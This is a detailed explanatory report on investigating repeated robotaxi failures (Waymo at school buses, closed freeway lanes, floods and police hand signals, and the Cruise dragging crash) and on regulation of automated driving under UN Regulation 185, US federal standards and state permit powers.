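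Records of crashes that do reach the database can lack the most useful facts, because no federal rule requires a car to record what its automation was doing. The NTSB could not determine why data from the San Antonio crash were missing. Ford blamed a loss of power, which is doubtful because police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the modules that did work, and without that help they could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

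The NTSB made two recommendations to NHTSA in April 2026 to close these gaps. H-26-2 would require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that the order covers. H-26-3 would extend the federal rule on event data recorders, which save data from the seconds around a crash. New Level 2 cars would have to record whether the automation was available and engaged, when attempts to engage it failed, what alerts the driver received and whether any related system had a fault.

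A 2024 NHTSA rule lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but added no automation data. The agency planned a further amendment to add some, then dropped it in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new models to save the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems, which in effect includes those that make up Level 2.

Both recommendations apply only to new cars, so they would improve the database slowly, and neither covers mileage. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. It closed that request in 2026, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable and the request superseded. Even if NHTSA adopts both new recommendations in full, the public will have better counts of Level 2 crashes but will still depend on manufacturers for the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates.

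## Investigating repeated failures and checking that a fix worked

Waymo's low injury rate is weak evidence that its cars stop for school buses. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped bus hits a child only if one is crossing at that moment. If one such pass in 500 hit a child (an invented rate), a fleet could pass 25 stopped buses, about the number of cases Austin and Atlanta had recorded by late 2025, and still have a 95% chance of hitting nobody. The crash figures would show the problem only after a car had hurt someone.

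Unlike human drivers, the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so a scene that confuses one car will probably confuse others. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shared software also makes repairs fast, since an update can reach every car within days. An investigator has to define the failure, count the situations in which it could have occurred, find the cause, and then check whether the fix worked in encounters after the update.

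### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA, the car crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and then turned left around it. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of this one incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened.

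It was right, but the number depends on who counts and what they count:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's school district | Passes of buses with stop arms out, May to November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin's school district | Illegal passes, in its letter of late 2025 | 19 |
| Austin's school district | Illegal passes, by 23 January 2026 | 23 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
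| NHTSA | Austin citations in its November 2026 summary | 8 |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives the Atlanta figure, and Education Week (2026) gives the later Austin figure, which comes from cameras on the buses. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential. Citations are the worst of these measures, because they require a camera, a district that reports the case and an officer who issues the ticket. The failure is better defined as any time a car passes a school bus when the law requires it to stop, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

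Waymo explained the cause in a notice filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

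The fault in the August release does not seem to explain every case. Atlanta's count starts in May, so any incident there before the release must have had another cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. An investigator who counted only cars affected by the August fault would miss that incident, although the children at the stop faced the same danger.

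Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. But the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and Waymo's own list of related citations runs to 14 November. An investigator should therefore match each incident to the software version on that car, since some of the five cars may still have had the old one. The four cases that Austin added between its two counts are harder to explain this way, and the district said that violations continued after the December recall.

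On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency is assessing whether the remedy was adequate, as it did after Tesla's Autopilot recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

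Because most of the incidents came after the remedy, the recall did not end the failure, but it may still have made it less frequent. The faulty release was on the road for about 40 school days before the fix, and the fleet has since driven through about 160. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. The daily rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.19, and the rate per vehicle would have fallen further because the fleet grew in the meantime. Calculating the actual size of any reduction would require the number of encounters, which nobody has published.

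The NTSB opened a parallel investigation on 23 January 2026. It is examining the 12 January incident and others in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation and contribute information to it. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, and its investigation can cover matters that a vehicle recall would not, such as how Waymo words its questions to remote workers. NHTSA's query can lead to a new or wider recall.

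### How many buses prove a fix

Suppose Waymo wants to show that its cars now fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. As with crash-free miles, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* takes about 3 / *p* encounters in a row without a failure. The table assumes a hypothetical fleet that encounters a total of 150 stopped buses each school day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed without a failure | Time needed |
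|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 school days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20 school days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 200 school days, more than a school year |

A single failure during the count raises the middle requirement from about 3,000 encounters to about 4,700. A good fix can also fail this test by bad luck, since repaired cars that fail once in 3,000 encounters have only a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 without a failure. A longer test of 10,000 encounters, with up to four failures allowed, is fairer because the same cars would pass about 76% of the time, while cars that fail once in 1,000 would pass only 3% of the time. The company and the regulator should agree on the rule before the counting starts, because they may be tempted to stop at a convenient moment.

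Counting encounters from the fleet's own logs can miss failures. If the software that searches the logs for stopped buses overlooks the same buses that the cars overlooked, the count will omit both the encounters and the failures. Matching the cars' positions to records from the school buses' GPS and stop-arm cameras would catch them. The encounters also need to be varied, because three thousand passes by the same 50 bus stops show little about how a car behaves when it meets a bus from a side street, as in Atlanta, or on a four-lane road, as in Austin.

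The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's statement about citations. Excluding the summer holiday, Austin had roughly 100 school days between the end of March and early November, and the invented fleet would have met 15,000 stopped buses in that time. If every failure led to a citation, having no citations would put the failure rate below one in 5,000. If only one failure in four did, the limit would be one in 1,250. The statement could therefore be good evidence of improvement, but only once Waymo publishes how many stopped buses its cars met and somebody estimates how many violations go unticketed.

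Whether a fix counts as adequate also depends on the benchmark. Waymo told NHTSA that its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, and it said after the update that its cars did better than people. Human drivers set a low standard here. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority involving human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Comparing them with Waymo's cars requires a rate per encounter, because people meet far more school buses than Waymos do. A careful driver, who hardly ever passes a stopped school bus, is a more suitable benchmark for a company that promotes its cars as safer than people.

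Companies can gather some of this evidence without letting the new software drive near children. They can replay the recorded failures in simulation, run the cars past a real bus on a closed track, and record what the new software would do while the old software or a person drives. Replays of known failures are a necessary check but a weak one, because the engineers wrote the fix to pass them.

### Closed freeway lanes

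Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes. The June recall followed 13 entries on three dates, which Waymo listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have put avoiding another freeway hazard first.

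Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Because the cars had been off the freeways for weeks, Waymo cannot have checked the fix on many new closures in ordinary driverless service. The evidence at relaunch must have come mostly from simulation and supervised driving.

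Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Nobody was hurt. An investigator would want to know why the count begins in October. The cause might be a season with more roadworks, the expansion of freeway rides to more customers, or a new software release, as with the school buses.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has confirmed the freeway ban that it imposed on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, who called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. Waymo also reacted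 more slowly than it had in May, when it pulled its cars off the freeways within a day. In November, the cars kept driving on freeways for six days after three of them entered a closure near Burlingame, and the incidents of 9 November happened during those six days.

The DMV has not published how many clean encounters would be enough to lift the ban. The bus arithmetic can supply a number if it counts closures instead of cars. Several cars that follow one another into the same closure make the same mistake for the same reason, so the 13 entries in spring amount to perhaps three independent failures. Ruling out a failure at more than one closure in 100 would take about 300 different closures without an entry. Waymo's specialists could gather these from behind the wheel, if the company counts it as a failure every time a specialist has to steer the car away from the cones.

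Waymo's second recall of November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Other traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a briefer but consistent account. A human driver knows that an order to wait still holds when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

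### Flooded roads

A company can also remedy a fault by keeping its cars away from the conditions that trigger it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but did not stop, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo called this an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet described the final remedy.

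The interim remedy depended on knowing where water would be. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, and several Waymos got stuck. One passenger's car stopped in water three times, and a remote worker had to reverse it out twice, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which weather forecasts don't predict, and Waymo did not answer. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

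Waymo had said by October that the problem was fixed. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, reported that the company paused service in San Francisco after a storm in November because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. This is the same failure if the cars drove into deep water, but it may be a different one if they stopped at the edge, avoiding the danger to themselves and blocking the road. An investigator should count the two separately, since fixing the first can cause more of the second.

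### Near schools

The most serious of Waymo's cases near schools is the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, in which a car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA (2026), the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

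Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver did not establish whether the car should have approached at about 17 mph. One collision is not enough to answer that question, but the fleet passes schools at drop-off time every weekday. Investigators could compare the speeds of all those cars beside double-parked vehicles with the speeds of careful local drivers in the same places. If Waymos are routinely faster, the company has a repeated failure that has so far led to one collision. If they are slower, the Santa Monica crash looks more like bad luck.

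A petition accuses Tesla's robotaxis of a simpler failure, speeding in school zones. The lower limit there usually applies only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so a car that relies on one stored limit for each street will use the wrong limit for part of the day. Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the request. The accusation is easy to test because the cars' logs contain their speed on each trip through an active school zone. Tesla could answer the petition by reporting the share of those trips on which its cars exceeded the limit, by how much, and on which software version.

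### Emergency scenes

Police and fire crews encounter a wider range of errors. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that robotaxis have repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. The power cut of December 2025 made this worse. In Los Angeles, a Waymo drove through a police standoff while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. On Interstate 280 on 6 November 2026, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

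These incidents are difficult to count because each agency records them in its own way, if at all. A city can fix that by giving dispatchers a single code for interference by a driverless car, with the time, the place and the delay. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of emergency calls that robotaxis came near would then give a rate. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that, under the state's new rules, officers can electronically order a company to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This helps at a long fire, but it would come too late for a standoff that begins thirty seconds before a car arrives.

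### Cruise in 2023

An investigation also depends on what the company discloses. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and it wrongly classified the crash as one. The car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

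Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash the next day. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. The firm also found that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and another $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

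Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after crashes of this kind. The correction was sensible, but regulators could have asked for it within days if they had known what the car did. Investigators of a driverless crash should therefore obtain the full recording, from well before the impact until somebody moves the car, and a written account of every movement it shows. Independent evidence matters for the same reason. Bus-mounted cameras, rather than company reports, established most of the Austin violations.

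### What the failures have in common, and what they imply

In each of these cases, the software followed a rule that works well in ordinary traffic, even though something in the scene should have overridden it.

| Case | What the software did | What should have overridden it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Cleared the way for a priority vehicle | The stop arm |
| Closed freeway lanes | Avoided another hazard, or saw no closure | Cones and closure signs |
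| Hand signals | Moved off when the junction looked clear | An officer's order to wait |
| Floods | Slowed down and carried on | Water too deep to cross |
| Cruise | Pulled over after a crash | A person under the car |

Some of these overriding facts are temporary rules that no map contains. Others are signals from a person, which a car has to interpret and remember, or unusual scenes that the engineers had not planned for. Better sensors alone would not have solved most of these cases. The San Antonio car had detected the water, and the Austin car that sent a query about the bus had already stopped for it.

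Waymo regards such errors as rare and correctable. It called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described the Atlanta school bus case as an "edge case". The company's history gives this view some support. In July 2025, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation of 22 reports of collisions and odd driving by Waymos without further action, citing two recalls that had updated the software (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). Waymo also corrected a known fault in thousands of cars within two weeks, whereas few human drivers change their habits after one mistake.

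Others think these systems have a limited understanding of scenes. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who thinks driverless cars are safer than people, told a local television station that "many times, it can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). On this view, each recall fixes one scene, and the system fails again in the next unfamiliar one. The school bus, freeway and flood problems all continued in some form after a first remedy, as we would expect if this view is right.

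The record does not yet show which view is right, because the fleet was growing throughout and nobody outside the companies knows how many encounters it had. If the errors are correctable, failures per encounter should fall with each release, and new kinds of failure should become rarer as the miles add up. If the limit is lasting, known failures will decline while new kinds keep appearing at about the same rate, especially after a company enters a new city or road type. Waymo has the data to check both predictions, and a regulator could require the company to report it every quarter.

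Until then, an assessor should treat a company's first remedy for this type of failure as provisional, and keep the cars out of the conditions concerned until new encounters support the remedy. The assessor should also test what a car does when it cannot interpret a scene, for example because of an unfamiliar barrier or a person giving unclear signals. Slowing early and stopping out of the way can be acceptable even if the engineers never planned for that scene, but a car that falls back on its ordinary rules will eventually meet a scene where those rules are wrong.

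## Checking what regulators require before and after deployment

NHTSA began investigating Waymo's school bus failures only after one of its cars had driven around a bus in Atlanta. No federal authority had examined the company's automated driving system (ADS) before it carried passengers. Under the rules that WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted on 24 June 2026, an approval authority or other assessor reviews the maker's safety argument before the vehicles go on sale, and the maker must report how they perform afterwards.

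WP.29 put almost the same technical requirements into two documents, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Their legal force differs because they belong to different treaties.

### Two treaties and one starting date

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that has 62 members, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Most members approve each type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals. Members may decline to apply individual regulations. Australia belongs to the agreement but issues no approvals.

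GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a GTR is a template that binds a country only once the country writes it into its own law. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Members should then start a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so has to tell WP.29 why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the United States could meet its obligation without adopting any of the requirements.

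Reports disagree about when the rules start. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote, while an AFP report in The Korea Herald quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. The treaty notice supports the later date. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified treaty members of Regulation 185 and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. More than half had already voted in favour. GTR 26 has no comparable date, because the June vote only entered it in a register of templates.

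No company can hold an approval under Regulation 185 in December 2026. If a maker describes its ADS as UN-approved, an assessor should ask for the regulation number. It will probably be 157, the older rule for Level 3 highway systems.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The new rules cover cars, buses and trucks at Level 3 and above, and impose five main duties. Waymo's school bus failures are a useful test of what each duty would add.

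The first duty is to run a *safety management system*, the company's processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk over the vehicle's whole life. Internal and external auditors periodically check these processes rather than the car. In Waymo's case, they would ask who had checked how the August 2025 software release handled stopped school buses before the company installed it.

The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The case must describe the operational design domain (ODD), including road types, weather and lighting. Under draft guidance, manufacturers should explain how they decided what a competent and careful driver would do, and allow for national differences. A claim about school buses would therefore need different evidence in Texas, where oncoming traffic often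 has to stop for them, than in a country without such a rule.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An amendment from June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulator, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues the forum's working papers, allows the assessor to choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. If the car crashes during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer must show that it has addressed the cause before receiving approval.

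Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authority, and update its list of hazards with what it learns. How well this works depends on which events count. SAE International proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. A company could argue that two dozen illegal passes of school buses, with nobody hurt, were not an unreasonable risk.

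Some researchers hope to catch such problems earlier with *leading indicators*, which count risky events that precede crashes. European Commission researchers tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both scores are good for crashes between vehicles, but a car that illegally passes a school bus on an empty road has plenty of distance and a long time to collision, so a manufacturer would need a separate indicator for broken traffic rules.

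Finally, the vehicle must record safety-relevant information about the ADS in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) sets the recording interval for images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would probably have shown when the Hyundai Genesis swerved away in the Philadelphia crash, but the new rules do not cover Level 2 cars like the Ford.

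WP.29 also adopted about 90 amendments to older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### A duty with no number

The draft's central hazard requirement is that the ADS must "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter to its driving. It must not cause a collision, and if it cannot avoid one, it should try to reduce the severity. Sidley, which quotes the draft, notes that it requires no particular technology. The draft does not specify how far away the system must detect a pedestrian, how many it may miss or how soon it must brake.

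The list of things an ADS must detect is open to interpretation. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the group agreed to revisit the definition later.

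The rules leave out a number because no single threshold fits every design and place. With the 0.3-second delay and 0.7 g braking of the parked-van example, a car at 75 mph needs about 300 feet to stop, so it would be sensible to require it to detect a stopped vehicle from at least that distance. A campus shuttle at 15 mph needs only 17 feet, and the same rule would make its operator pay for sensors it doesn't need, while a limit set for the shuttle would be too short for a freeway. Rain, road layout and the habits of local drivers also change the distance needed. A fixed test can also favour the technology that existed when regulators wrote it, and companies may tune their cars to pass it.

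Regulation 157 weakens the first part of this argument. The threshold in its formula for cut-ins rises with the difference in speed between the two cars, so one rule works at both 30 km/h and 130 km/h. Regulators could write similar formulas for a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian in plain view. But each formula covers one kind of situation, and a robotaxi in a city encounters far more kinds than a car keeping its lane on a motorway, so a complete set of formulas is unrealistic.

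Critics object that without numerical requirements, authorities may accept very different evidence. The invented fleet of 1,000 robotaxis described earlier met about 110 pedestrians a year stepping out too close from behind parked vans. One authority could find the risk reasonable if the cars avoid 99% of these pedestrians and hit about one a year, while another could find it reasonable only if they avoid 99.9% and hit about one every nine years.

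Mutual recognition makes the difference more important, because a manufacturer can apply to the more lenient authority and sell the car in the stricter country. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they applied only to those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A receiving country therefore relies heavily on the granting authority's judgment. Under the 1958 agreement, it can act against vehicles that differ from what was approved, but this doesn't help if the approval itself was too lenient.

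The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, made a related objection to the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. It argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should prove that they meet it. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer does much of both tasks.

The unfinished guidance document should help authorities apply the rules more consistently, but it may be less precise than earlier drafts. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how many tests of a system's fallback are sufficient, and its proposal removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods. The United Kingdom has since found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provisions. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles has set up a workshop, running until November 2028, where authorities can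 compare how they apply the rules.

The argument against a single threshold is sound, but it does not justify having no thresholds. Authorities could keep the safety case for scenes that can't be listed in advance and add a few formula-based tests for predictable ones, such as a stopped car, an unobstructed pedestrian and a closed lane. Until they do, an assessor who receives a foreign approval should ask for the acceptance criteria behind it as well as the certificate.

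### What the second phase has to settle

WP.29 extended the drafting group's mandate by three years, and the second phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its work plan includes many of the problems that robotaxis have already had:

- **Remote support.** A British paper separates four activities: switching off an ADS from a distance, watching over a fleet, advising a vehicle and driving one. It suggests a possible requirement for what the vehicle does when expected help does not arrive. Waymo's cars faced that situation in the San Francisco power cut.
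- **Handing control back.** Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want clearer rules for Level 3 cars. The car would use stronger warnings if the person did not respond, release control gradually and stop safely if the person was not ready in time. It would also suspend any video or game that it had allowed while it was driving.
- **Single-model systems.** Japan wants the group to consider whether cars driven by a single neural network need requirements of their own.
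- **Police and emergency vehicles.** Draft guidance already expects an ADS to have some way of detecting and following an officer's instructions, but allows remote workers to help or the officer to drive the car.
- **Descriptions and signals.** The group left out a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, and rules on how a driverless car should communicate with people outside it.

The timetable is slow compared with the growth of the fleets. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 for intermediate proposals and January 2029 for the final ones. The first version is expected to take effect a year after the working party approved it in January 2026. At the same pace, rules on remote support could take effect in early 2029 at best and early 2030 at worst, so city officials who need them sooner will have to write their own.

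### United States: a test for the brakes, none for the driving

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, none of which measures how an ADS drives. The standards mostly regulate equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and many of them assume a human driver.

FMVSS 135, the brake standard, does not limit how long a driverless car can take to recognise a hazard. In its basic test, a car, driverless or not, must stop from 62 mph within about 230 feet, measured from when braking begins. If the system recognises a hazard one second late at that speed, the car travels another 91 feet before it brakes. FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard, will test detection, but only with dummy vehicles and dummy pedestrians, and not before September 2029.

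In June 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing vehicles that only an ADS can drive to omit the brake pedal. The current standard requires one, and Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this requirement as an unworkable barrier for cars with no manual controls. The Brake Report (2026) notes that the stopping distances would not change. The test currently limits the force on the pedal to between 65 and 500 newtons. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would instead specify an equivalent command. NHTSA took comments until 26 August. A March proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would similarly drop the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls.

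These changes are reasonable, since a passenger doesn't need a pedal or a gear display. They remove obstacles to deployment but add no test of what the ADS detects. Until the changes are final, a company whose car lacks a required control needs either an exemption or an argument that the car meets the current wording of the rules. An assessor should ask which applies to a car such as Tesla's Cybercab.

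NHTSA also plans a standard for how an ADS drives. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would first ask for comments on "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an ADS needs, and on tests to measure them. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency aims to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

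This plan differs from the UN approach partly because American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" is hard to turn into a test that two laboratories would score the same way. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The public could compare systems by their results on a set of tests, but those tests could have the same weakness as the braking ratings, in which cars do well in the listed scenarios and fail in similar ones. For example, Waymo's cars could learn to stop for the bus in the test and still pass one when approaching from a side street.

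Other federal measures are voluntary or have ended. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025 to review ADS vehicles and their makers' safety processes. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for new guidance with 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. NHTSA will accept comments until July 2027, and companies will not have to follow the guidance. The binding federal tools are still crash reports under the Standing General Order and recalls, both of which apply after the vehicles are on the road.

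### A federal bill and the states' powers

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would require NHTSA to write a new kind of safety standard based on a safety case. It would also allow vehicles without manual controls and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Industry groups support the bill, and unions oppose it.

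The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee forwarded it to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, the latest action listed by Congress Docket, a site that tracks the House record. The full committee approved a separate vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 to 1. Responsibility for heavy trucks is split between one House committee and NHTSA, which deal with how vehicles are built, and another committee and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which deal with how trucking companies operate them (Holland & Knight, 2026). A proposed framework for driverless trucks went through the second committee.

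Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a serious omission, because manufacturers have less reason to fix weak arguments in advance if the regulator sees the safety case only after something has gone wrong. By contrast, under Regulation 185 an authority reads the safety case before it approves the vehicle.

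The bill's effect on state powers matters more while no federal behaviour standard exists. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry paying passengers. The department can also restrict the permits it issues, as it did with Cruise's within three weeks of the 2023 crash and with Waymo's in November 2026. NHTSA issues no permits for driverless services, so it has none to withdraw.

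Companies argue for a single national rule because a truck or robotaxi service that crosses a state line otherwise faces two sets of requirements. This is a fair complaint, particularly about freight. But NHTSA cannot yet approve or suspend a service, and the states' power to do so has been the fastest way to stop cars. Any national law should give a federal body that power before taking it from the states.

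More than half of the states have laws on autonomous vehicles, and the laws vary widely, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*. Texas relies mostly on a company's written declaration that its vehicles can stop safely. An Ohio bill would also require vehicles to be able to stop safely, along with $1 million of insurance, and would stop cities from writing their own rules. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, the attorney Mike Maillis warned that injured people might have to prove a design flaw, and argued for automatic liability instead. A bill in Washington, DC, would cap the number of vehicles at 800 across all operators and require supervised and then driverless testing before they could carry passengers, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.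 A cap limits the damage from any fault that all the vehicles share.

### The European Union, Britain and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in which no occupant has to be ready to drive. It applies to passenger and freight services in set areas or between fixed hubs, and to automated valet parking. EU law initially limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 of each type a year. A 2026 amendment added detailed requirements and assessments for the parking feature.

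The annexes to the European Commission text are more specific than Regulation 185. They require the assessor to consider ordinary, critical and failure scenarios, and they include an analysis of the objects and events the vehicle will meet in its ODD. Some scenarios have numerical limits, such as one on when the car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in, but no annex sets a general distance or miss rate for detecting hazards. ETSC complained that a draft of the rules required vehicles to anticipate danger but offered no way to verify that they did.

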